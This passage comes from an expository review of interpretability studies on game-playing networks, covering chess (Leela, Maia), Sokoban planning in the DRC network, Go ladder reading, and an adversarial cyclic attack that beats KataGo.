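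This suggests another explanation for p.b.'s finding that Leela can choose a mating move even when its value head does not predict a win. The value head may reflect both whether a win exists and how likely the network is to continue correctly. This explanation is incomplete, because the value head learned from games in which search chose the moves, and search would have found nearly all of these wins.

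### Steering against safety

To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which concepts each layer's policy favours. They used the terms of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation. For a concept c and a layer's move probabilities π, the preference is

preference = Σ π(m) · (c after move m − c before it)

where the sum runs over all legal moves. With invented numbers, suppose a quiet move improves the king-safety score by 20 and a sacrifice lowers it by 50. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of 14 − 15, or −1. If the next layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, its preference is 18 − 5, or 13, so the policy has shifted towards king safety.

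They calculated this for 10,000 positions from computer games. In the early and middle layers, the policies favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers shift towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

For the steering experiment, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the full network's preference for a concept. Averaged over many positions and squares, this gives one direction v per concept and layer. They then changed the activations h on every square to

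h′ = h + α · H · v

where H is the average size of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength and sign. The best setting made the network care less about reducing the opponent's threats, with α = −0.5 at layer 13. On 10,000 general puzzles it solved 519 that the network had failed and lost 129 that it had solved. The success rate rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Random directions did much worse. On the forgotten puzzles that had played no part in choosing the setting, steering recovered 71.7 per cent.

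Steering also worked at layer 2, well before the layers where the solutions disappear, but about three quarters of the improvement in the log odds of the right move still arose in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening what the final layer does, not by producing a better solution before that layer.

### What the training and the search would have chosen

Leela's policy head may have learned its preference for quiet moves from the search it imitates. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings used in the original self-play. The search made a median of 861 visits per puzzle. On average, 93.1 per cent of visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned the solutions from them. They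 probably never did, so the network must have carried over a preference it learned from other positions.

In a second experiment, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much this preference weakens the engine when it plays with search. They compared the normal network with a version that takes its policy from layer 13. Both use the same value head. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move at each search budget.

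| Puzzles | Policy read from | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Output | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Output | 100% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The results of 0 and 100 per cent at a budget of one follow from how the researchers selected the puzzles, so the larger budgets are more informative. The normal network needs far more search to find the forgotten solutions because its policy head gives them low priors. By 800 positions, the difference has almost disappeared. On solved puzzles, the layer 13 version catches up after eight positions. Search can correct the final layer's mistakes here because the value head accurately rates the position after the right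 move.

### A concept of safety or a habit of safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues call the displaced preference a safety prior, meaning an expectation learned from typical games. Either a positional concept of safety or a general habit could produce forgotten puzzles. The concept would represent how exposed a particular king is and what an attack gains in return. The habit would lower the probability of all sacrifices and other violent moves, because they usually fail.

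They tested a simple form of the habit explanation, in which the safety terms merely mark certain types of move. They measured how well each of 31 Stockfish terms distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the alternatives in the same position. Steering tended to work better with terms that distinguished these moves well, with a moderate correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicts, so move type explains only part of the effect.

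The fourth term, the player's own king safety, was only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers. This matters because king safety is the most clearly positional of the four terms, while the most effective term, the opponent's threats, is mostly tactical.

The way the researchers found the direction also limits what we can conclude from it. They searched for a change to the activations that makes the policy choose moves with different Stockfish scores, rather than first identifying activations that represent king safety and then changing those. A direction found this way will alter play as intended whether or not the network has anything like Stockfish's concept. They also added the same direction to every square in every position, which could make the network play riskier moves but contains no information about which king is in danger.

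Steering solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles in which no layer had ranked the solution first, so it cannot have been recovering a layer's first choice there. A general shift towards aggressive moves would explain this better, since puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive. In the forgotten set, 98.3 per cent of solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

However, the final layer adds about 600 rating points in ordinary play, so its changes must help far more often than they hurt. It is therefore more than a crude bias towards caution, and may combine real judgement about which attacks will fail with a caution that is too strong in rare positions. The experiments show that a learned preference for safer-looking moves can outweigh a solution computed by look-ahead, but not that this preference comes from a positional concept of king safety.

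### Removing single features from Leela

Lin and colleagues changed more specific parts of a newer Leela network. A single activation usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so removing it tells researchers little. Lin and colleagues therefore trained replacements for the two parts of every layer, the attention heads and the feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. Each replacement reproduces the original part's output as a sum of features from a large collection, only a few of which can be active on a square at once. They trained both types of replacement on 800 million squares from human games.

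To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active and wrote a rule to describe them. They then measured precision, the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall, the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature was active. A feature for enemy knights scored 100 per cent on both. A feature for squares where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate had 64.5 per cent precision and 75.2 per cent recall.

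Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, also scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were. The feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original neurons. The features also scored higher than the neurons for complexity, but their scores were still modest, at 2.25 and 2.54. The features seem easier for researchers to name than the neurons, which is useful for removal experiments, but consistent activations do not show that the network relies on a feature.

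The removal experiments test directly whether the encoded concepts decide the move. Lin and colleagues used the position in which the network misses a mate in one, where White's queen captures on h7, supported by a bishop on d3. They made the following changes one at a time.

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three attention features from passing information from the bishop to h7 | 23.4% |
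| Subtract those features at twice their strength | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as covered by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn itself from the board | 91.7% |

Changing the bishop and rook features has the effects a chess player would expect. A queen needs support to capture next to the king, and a rook covering h7 could recapture. Adding the rook feature on h7 also weakened or eliminated several later features that represent attacks by the queen. These results meet the definition of use well, since each change concerns a nameable fact and affects the move as expected. However, removing the bishop's information from its normal route had only a small effect, probably because several layers carry similar information.

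The effect of removing the g2 pawn's feature is harder to interpret. The pawn protects White's queen on h3. When Lin and colleagues removed the feature, a later feature for queen exchanges became 37 per cent weaker. They suggest that the network then treated the queen as unprotected and became more likely to move it, which would mean that it chose the mate for the wrong reason.

But their own figures do not fully support this explanation. The probability of another queen move, a capture on d7, fell from 26.1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, although that move would also have taken the queen out of danger. When they weakened the queen-exchange feature directly, the probability of mate rose by less than four percentage points. They also tested whether the network was responding to the threat of a rook attack on g7, but the probability of the move that this threat should discourage fell by only about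 three points. The pawn feature clearly affects the choice, but the experiments do not explain most of its influence.

The features that Lin and colleagues list are mostly narrow. They include:

- the locations of particular pieces
- the squares a king, knight or bishop can reach
- captures and queen exchanges
- threats of checkmate and other tactics
- the start and destination squares of the chosen move

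Two features in the last layer mark positions that the network rates as very good or very bad, but they do not show why it rates them that way. None of the listed features represents a weak pawn, an outpost or a king's long-term shelter. This is only weak evidence that the network lacks such concepts, because the list is incomplete and weighted towards features that a short rule can describe. A positional concept might depend on the whole board and so be hard to recognise from the squares where a feature is most active. The experiments therefore give good evidence that Leela uses facts about piece control and immediate threats, but little evidence about whether it uses lasting advantages.

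### Networks that encode a threat and ignore it

The Maia models learned from human games, not from self-play. They predict the move a person would make and take the player's rating as an input, so researchers can change how well a model plays without changing its parameters or the position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used Maia-2 to test whether weaker play comes with weaker representations of chess concepts.

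Researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. They then trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, which cover control of squares, the safety of the king and queen, tactics and positional structure. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time. Their accuracy hardly varied with the rating setting, and a probe trained at one setting also worked at the others. Maia-2 can therefore encode that its queen is under attack and still predict a move that leaves the queen under attack.

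Jiao and colleagues tested whether concepts that a probe can read are also useful for choosing a move. They retrained only the policy head, a single layer in Maia-2, with a separate head for each of 71 concepts and the best move as the target. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Heads trained only on activations from the highest setting still reached 80.0 per cent. The activations at low settings thus contain most of the information needed for the stronger move.

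It is less certain that each head relies on the concept it was trained for. Every training position for a given head contains the same concept, such as an attack on the queen. A head could therefore learn to save the queen every time without checking whether it is under attack. This would also explain why these heads usually performed worse than the original head on positions chosen for other concepts.

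In a more direct test, a steering experiment, Jiao and colleagues strengthened internal features associated with each concept, again at settings below 1200. The share of best moves rose to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they strengthened random features. Strengthening the concept features made the network act on a concept more often, although the accuracy of the probes used to read the concepts changed by less than one percentage point on average.

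One would expect Maia-2 to encode concepts without using them, because its training rewards it for reproducing beginners' mistakes. The network may need to detect a threat to predict that a beginner will overlook it. Leela's training gives no such reward, so the forgotten puzzles are better evidence that a network trained to win can also encode a concept without using it. Jiao and colleagues also limit their claim to facts that a program can label from the current board, leaving long-term positional judgement and plans of several moves for future work.

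Another study looked at which parts of a Maia model affect the move at different ratings. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 attention heads in Maia-3, one at a time, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500. For each setting, he calculated the average depth at which the heads influence a move's score:

average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

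If a head in layer 2 has an effect of 2 and one in layer 5 has an effect of 1, the average layer weighted by effect is (4 + 5) / 3, or 3. Doubling the later head's effect raises the average to 3.5, even though the earlier head's effect is unchanged.

Litman found a similar change in Maia-3. For knight forks that attack the king and queen, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest settings. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same throughout. The effects of two deeper heads grew four- to eightfold, and together accounted for about 30 per cent of the total at the highest setting. One of these heads mostly follows the way a knight moves. The network thus keeps its simpler computation at higher settings but relies increasingly on more specialised computations.

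The average depth also rose for quiet moves and outright blunders, so the change is not specific to tactics. It does not simply reflect confidence, because the blunders became less probable as the rating increased. But removing a head shows only that a move's score depends on that head, not which concept the head carries. The quiet moves come closest to positional play. Litman defines them as moves that give no check, capture nothing, create no attack and do not leave the moved piece free to take. Their greater depth could come from better positional judgement or from more careful checking for tactics.

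## Long plans in Sokoban, Go and chess

Removing or strengthening a feature can show what determines a single move, but chess players also explain series of moves by a plan. In one well-known manoeuvre, White's knight travels from b1 to d2, f1, g3 and finally f5, where it joins an attack on the black king. This takes four moves and threatens little until the end, and Black can respond in many ways.

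Four testable conditions define a plan:

1. The system's activations represent a goal or a course of later actions before the system carries them out.
2. That representation guides the present action, so changing it changes what the system does next.
3. The representation persists from move to move, or the system rebuilds it each time, so that it guides a series of moves.
4. When something blocks the course, the representation changes and the system acts on the new one.

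The first two conditions resemble a definition in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which calls any sequence of future actions a plan. A network "causally represents" its plan if a simple probe can extract the plan from the activations, and if editing the activations changes the actions to match the edited plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also requires the system to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The fourth condition makes this evaluation observable, because a system that drops a route when a wall blocks it must have detected that the route would fail.

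Look-ahead along one forced line meets only part of this definition. Leela used the rook's later move to h4 to choose the knight sacrifice on g6, but Black had only one reply. The experiment did not test whether a representation guided several moves in a row or persisted when Black replied differently. Bush and colleagues also note that the look-ahead study does not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

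A series of moves can also look planned without meeting any of the conditions. The value head might rate White's position slightly higher each time the knight gets nearer to the black king. The program would then bring the knight to f5 one improvement at a time, without representing that square at the start. This could explain even a stop on f1, where a knight does less than on d2. If knights on f1 usually moved on to better squares in the training games, the value head could rate f1 highly for that reason alone. The "consistent purpose" that Sadler saw in AlphaZero's games could arise with or without a plan, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which.

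### Sokoban and the DRC network

The most detailed evidence of plans inside a game-playing network comes from Sokoban, a one-player puzzle in which an agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

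*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the network that the later studies examine. The DRC is recurrent, which means that it has a memory, a set of activations for every square that it updates and carries over to the next move. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Each move therefore follows nine layers of computation, plus whatever the memory already contains.

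The DRC has no tree search, and it received neither the rules nor a simulator for trying out moves. It learned from rewards on 900,000 levels, gaining points for putting boxes on targets and solving levels, and losing a little for every step. Any planning it does was therefore not copied from a planner, which makes it a cleaner case than AlphaZero, whose policy head learned to imitate a search.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra thinking time. The DRC did all three. It solved 99 per cent of new levels of the easiest grade, compared with 84 per cent for a network that imagined moves using an explicit model of the game. After training on levels with four boxes, its success rate was only 3.5 percentage points lower on levels with seven. It also solved about 5 per cent more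 of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start.

The gain from standing still is the most interesting result, because the board stays the same and only the network's memory can change. But a network with a large set of rules of thumb might also need several steps to settle on an answer. On the hardest levels, a conventional tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent in ten hours, while a large DRC alone solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes.

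### Reading and changing the plan

Bush's and Taufeeque's groups each trained probes on a DRC at about the same time. For every square, their most useful probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off it, or that the agent never will. If a box will move two squares down and then two to the right, the probe should output "down" on the first two squares of the route and "right" on the next two. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

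In Bush and colleagues' version, the probe read only the 32 activations that one layer holds for a given square. It did far better than a probe trained on the raw board, but that probe read only the square or its immediate neighbours. The difference therefore mainly shows that the network had brought information from the rest of the board into the square's activations.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probe on hard levels, where a greedy approach fails. The probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is a long way ahead in a game where the median solution to the easiest training levels takes 30 steps. They left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

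To find out whether the network uses these predictions, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations h on a square by the smallest amount that would make the probe report a chosen direction:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / |p|²

Here p is the probe's list of weights for that direction, and α is the minimum score after the edit. If α is 30 and the current score p · h is 4, the edit raises the score to 30. If the score is already 35, the edit leaves it unchanged. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

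The box then moved in the chosen direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. Many of the failures occurred because the network avoided pushing a box where it would get stuck, so it apparently checks an imposed step against other things it represents. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent, though this is a generous measure.

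Bush and colleagues tried to change a whole route instead of a single step. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one of the boxes. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its direction for the appropriate arrow to the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route, both with these directions and with random ones of similar size.

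| Route changed | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The two groups got different results when they tried to change the agent's own route. Bush and colleagues succeeded almost every time, but in Taufeeque's experiment the probe for the agent's direction changed the move in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent by the generous measure. The levels probably explain much of the difference. In the handmade levels, the agent first walks a long way without touching a box. In ordinary levels, it spends many steps pushing boxes, and during those steps the plan for the box determines where the agent goes.

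Plans also changed in both studies. In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, the arrows first trace an obvious route. When that route turns out to be impossible, they disappear from it and form a longer one. In other examples, the network reassigns a box to a different target, or changes its route when the researchers add or remove walls during the level. These examples were selected, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how reliably it does so. Taufeeque and colleagues report that when they stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

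### Pacing to gain time

The represented plan also improves with extra computing time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probe's predictions of its later behaviour improved from tick to tick. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plans also grew longer. When the DRC needed extra time to solve a level but didn't get it, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which suggests that it acted before its plan covered the remaining boxes.

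The trained agent sometimes gains this time by itself, by walking in a small circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most beginning in the first five steps. They compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in other levels. The plan was worse when a cycle began, with a probe score of 51 out of 100 against 68 in the other levels, but it then improved about 60 per cent faster per step.

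The agent might still have been pacing for some other reason, such as confusion about a difficult level. Two further experiments make this less likely. In one, forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. In the other, the researchers made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path as it had without the intervention for at least 30 steps. Walking in a circle evidently contributed little except time, so most of these cycles seem to help the agent plan.

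### How the network extends, checks and drops a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the DRC builds its routes. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Each channel has one activation for each square, so it forms a map of the board. They inspected every channel and found that 59 map future paths. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move right.

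These path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. When the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current board, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

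The network constructs a path with kernels, small grids of weights that pass activation from a square to its neighbours:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate a few squares next to them.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen these segments square by square, forward from the box and backward from the target. Separate kernels handle straight lines and turns, and the straight ones are stronger, so a path turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
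3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which stops the extension.
4. The same kernels pass this negative activation back along the path and erase its last few squares.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one test level, the path growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it can continue straight up or turn. It goes up because the straight kernels are stronger, then hits a wall, turns and hits a second wall. Negative activation from the second wall spreads back towards the junction and weakens the upward branch. The other branch is then stronger, and it joins the path growing from the box, completing the route.

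Taufeeque and colleagues then flipped the activations at the wall from negative to positive. The network kept the failed branch and drew a route straight through the wall. On a larger set of levels, the same change preserved path segments that the network would otherwise have erased. It did so in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 49 per cent in the channels for moves within about ten steps. This is better evidence for the fourth condition than the examples of changing arrows, because it shows what makes the network drop a blocked route.

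The channels for distant moves also let the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times, as any long plan on a small board may require. The network keeps the later move in a long-term channel and copies it to a short-term one once the earlier move is over.

It is less clear that the network compares complete plans and picks the best. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque's group looked for a representation of each plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search in this sense. The 2025 study likens the strength of a path's activation to a value, since targets strengthen paths, obstacles weaken them and the network follows the stronger path. But this value does not account for length. When the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of completion,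 it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to prefer whichever route connects first, which in normal play is usually the shortest.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four other DRC networks that they trained separately, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. Its range is limited because activation fades as a path gets longer. The original network fails on simple zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 squares wide, which is consistent with fading being the cause. Other behaviour remains unexplained, including how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

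### Planning without memory

Leela's network has no memory of this kind, so its activations don't carry over to the next move. One might conclude that it decides afresh each time and cannot have a plan.

But the board shows how far a plan has got. Suppose a correspondence player forgets everything between moves, but always thinks of the route to g3 and f5 on seeing a knight on f1. The player's moves will be as consistent as if the player had remembered the plan. The third condition therefore allows a system to rebuild its plan on each move, as long as the plan it represents is the remainder of the one it represented on the move before.

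A system without memory must form the same plan whenever it sees the same position, however the game got there. If two plans are equally good, it may start one and then turn back, unless the first step makes that plan look better than the other. The earlier positions in AlphaZero's and Leela's input record recent moves but not the reasons for them. A network without memory also has to finish planning within a fixed number of layers. Pacing to gain time would not help, because it would start planning from scratch after every step.

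Sokoban offers some evidence on how much memory matters. Guez and colleagues trained a large ResNet, which has no memory. It solved 96 per cent of the easiest levels, and the DRC solved 99 per cent. A small DRC whose memory they wiped at every step still solved about 95 per cent. They then made the medium-difficulty set from levels that this small network had failed ten times in a row, and the best DRC with memory solved 95 per cent of those. Memory may account for much of that difference, but the best DRC also did far more computation for each move.

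Bush and colleagues report evidence that a ResNet plans, which good results alone would not show, and Taufeeque and colleagues report a causal plan representation in another ResNet. A network therefore seems able to rebuild a plan at every step, at least when the whole course is visible on the board and no opponent interferes.

### Reading ladders in Go

Unlike the Sokoban work, the Go work involves an opponent and the kind of network that AlphaZero uses. Players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 board, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a stone with only one adjacent empty point. The defender adds a stone to gain another, the attacker fills one again, and the pattern continues as a staircase across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. But if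 another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path, the defender can connect to it and escape.

Playing out a ladder can take about 60 moves, according to xela's forum post *How LZ reads out ladders*. Almost all of them are forced, so a ladder is closer to a very long tactic than to a strategic plan. A player can also take a shortcut by looking along the diagonal for a breaker.

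*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) studies how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, judges ladders without search. Its network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and its input contains no information about ladders. Du built 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one.

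Du then used activation patching, copying activations from the position with a breaker into the position without one. If L is the logarithm of the move's probability, the size of the effect is

effect = (L after patching − L without breaker) / (L with breaker − L without breaker)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 100 per cent means the network treated the ladder as broken. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 per cent. On the average figures, that lowers the probability from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 per cent.

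The judgement forms about as early as it can. Information in this network travels at most two squares per layer, so in one of the positions the breaker can't affect the ladder move before the fourth layer. By that layer, channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards. The patching result is consistent with a network that has learned to look along the diagonal, and also with one that follows the staircase step by step in its early layers. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form the signal in channel 118, but together they accounted for only about 40 per cent of its effect.

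Du's analysis covers ladders running in one of the four possible directions. The network has separate mechanisms for the others, so it evidently did not learn one rule for all ladders. Channel 118 also seems to represent the ladder's outcome rather than the moves that make it up. This outcome guides the present move, as the second condition requires, but Du did not show that the network represents any of the later stones.

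Ladders are also surprisingly hard for self-trained Go programs. A paper on ELF OpenGo, another such program, describes tests on 100 ladder positions throughout training, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*. The program still made mistakes late in training, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced but did not eliminate them. A program's judgement about what will happen dozens of moves later can therefore be useful but unreliable.

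### Strategic plans in chess

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a chess network representing a strategic plan, such as regrouping a knight for a later attack, and using it over a series of moves. The closest evidence in chess is still look-ahead in forced lines, and Leela looks ahead only weakly to the player's third move after the current one. In the knight's journey to f5, that third move is the one that puts the knight on f5.

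The Sokoban results make such plans more plausible. They show that a network can develop long plans without a built-in planner and store them as simple markings on the squares involved. Leela also stores information about later moves on the squares they involve. Its knight-movement heads could in principle link d2 to f1, f1 to g3 and g3 to f5 in successive layers, much as the DRC extends a path square by square. Nobody seems to have tested this.

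There are also reasons to expect something different in chess. Taufeeque and colleagues warn in the 2025 study that transformers may learn another algorithm, and Leela's network is a transformer. Leela's training may also reward internal planning less, because a tree search outside the network does part of the planning during play. More importantly, a Sokoban agent can plan its complete solution in advance, because boxes move only when it pushes them. In chess, Black may exchange the knight on g3 or attack in the centre, and White then has to postpone the knight's journey or give it up. The exact moves depend on Black's replies, so a strategic plan has to represent what the regrouping is for.

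This makes the Sokoban experiment harder to repeat. A researcher could train a probe to predict, for each square, which white piece will arrive there next. But in openings where the knight usually goes to f5, the probe could succeed by recognising the opening. A better test would compare positions with similar pawns and pieces where the knight's journey makes sense in some but not in others, for example because Black can guard f5 with a pawn. If the network has a plan, the predicted route should change when f5 is no longer available. Weakening the representation of f5 should also make the knight less likely to take the first step to d2 and, when the network reaches the later positions, the steps to f1 and g3. The effect on the later steps matters most, because an effect on the first move alone would again be evidence only of look-ahead.

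## Concepts in unfamiliar positions

A chess player who knows what a weak pawn is can point one out in a position that nobody has ever reached. More generally, anyone who has a concept can apply it across its whole range, including to new cases. Most of the experiments so far used positions from ordinary games, where a broad concept and a large stock of narrow patterns usually lead to the same move. They lead to different moves more often in positions unlike those the network trained on, which are called out of distribution.

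### From a failure to a missing concept

When a network plays badly in such positions, some researchers infer that it lacks the concept it needed. The full argument runs:

1. A system that has a concept can apply it to every case in the concept's range.
2. The network plays badly in certain unfamiliar positions within that range.
3. It plays badly there because it fails to apply the concept.
4. So the network does not have the concept.

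People often fail to meet the standard in the first premise. Someone who understands addition still gets long sums wrong, and a grandmaster short of time can overlook a pinned piece. If one failure proved that a concept was missing, hardly anyone would have any concepts. The claim about the cause of the bad play needs its own evidence, because a bad move does not prove that the network failed to represent what mattered. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's middle layers contained the solution, but its last layer dropped it.

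A weaker premise, which is easier to defend, is that someone who has a concept will usually apply it correctly to new cases unless something interferes, such as haste or tiredness. Errors caused by such interference are irregular, extra thinking time removes most of them, and a person who has had one explained will avoid close variants of it. If an error recurs reliably, persists with extra thinking time and needs correcting again for every variant, the concept probably doesn't cover those cases. Researchers have examined whether an error made by Go programs has these three properties.

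### Life and death in Go

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. A group's liberties are the empty points that the opponent must fill to capture it. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can fill an eye only if that takes the group's last liberty, because a stone placed there would otherwise have no liberties itself. A group with two eyes is therefore permanently safe, or "alive", since the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is "dead", even if its stones stay on the board until the end of the game.

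When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins. Strong players recognise most of these outcomes long before either side plays them out. Life in Go is thus a lasting feature that can matter without any immediate capture, so it resembles king safety more closely than a ladder does.

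In Go, liberties and eyes decide whether a group lives, regardless of its overall shape. The same rules apply whether the group forms a ring or runs in a line. Rings are rare in normal games, but a beginner who can count liberties needs no new concept to deal with one.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

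The first adversary tricked KataGo's network, playing without search, into passing when the strict scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary the win. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary. This adversary, trained with about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo, found a different weakness.

In a typical game, the adversary plays poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90 per cent. From move 20 the adversary builds a small, dead-looking group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones eventually form a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside, which takes more than 100 moves. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move until the adversary plays move 189, after which it loses the ring and the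 game. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's results for different KataGo search budgets. The adversary searched 600 positions per move.

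| KataGo's search budget | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, without being good at Go. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and novices beat it, including one of the researchers.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program on the server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

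With no further training, the adversary also beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142, though it had never played either program. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. Pelrine's wins are better evidence about the nature of the error, because they show that a person can state the attack in a sentence and adapt it to a new opponent. The attack therefore cannot depend on an exact sequence of moves that happens to confuse one network.

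### Why more search did not remove the error

Search corrected the network's choice of the poisoned pawn because the value head's output reflected the trapped queen one move later. With a doomed ring, the value head rates the position as won until shortly before the capture, so the search's averages don't change until it reaches almost that far. Until then, the favourable values steer the search towards the losing moves.

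More search helps KataGo if the capture is near enough. Pelrine picked out ten moments when KataGo had its last chance to win but chose the wrong move after searching about 1,600 positions. When it searched 500,000, it ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten cases. Those games were against an early version of the adversary. The final version, whose training included opponents with much larger search budgets, made captures that KataGo had to look further ahead to see. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games against each version and found that the average distance from KataGo's last chance to the capture had grown from 6.4 to 8.4 moves. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a budget of a million positions, it could not find the right move even with a billion.

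Eight moves is not far for a Go player to read when the replies are fairly obvious, and an unlimited search would find every rescue. KataGo's failure with realistic amounts of search shows how much its search depends on the network's judgement of which groups are alive. It also suggests that KataGo's excellent judgement of ordinary groups comes largely from the network, since this much search cannot correct the network's judgement when it is wrong. The error looks serious by the standard for human slips, because it recurs reliably and persists even with an enormous amount of extra search.

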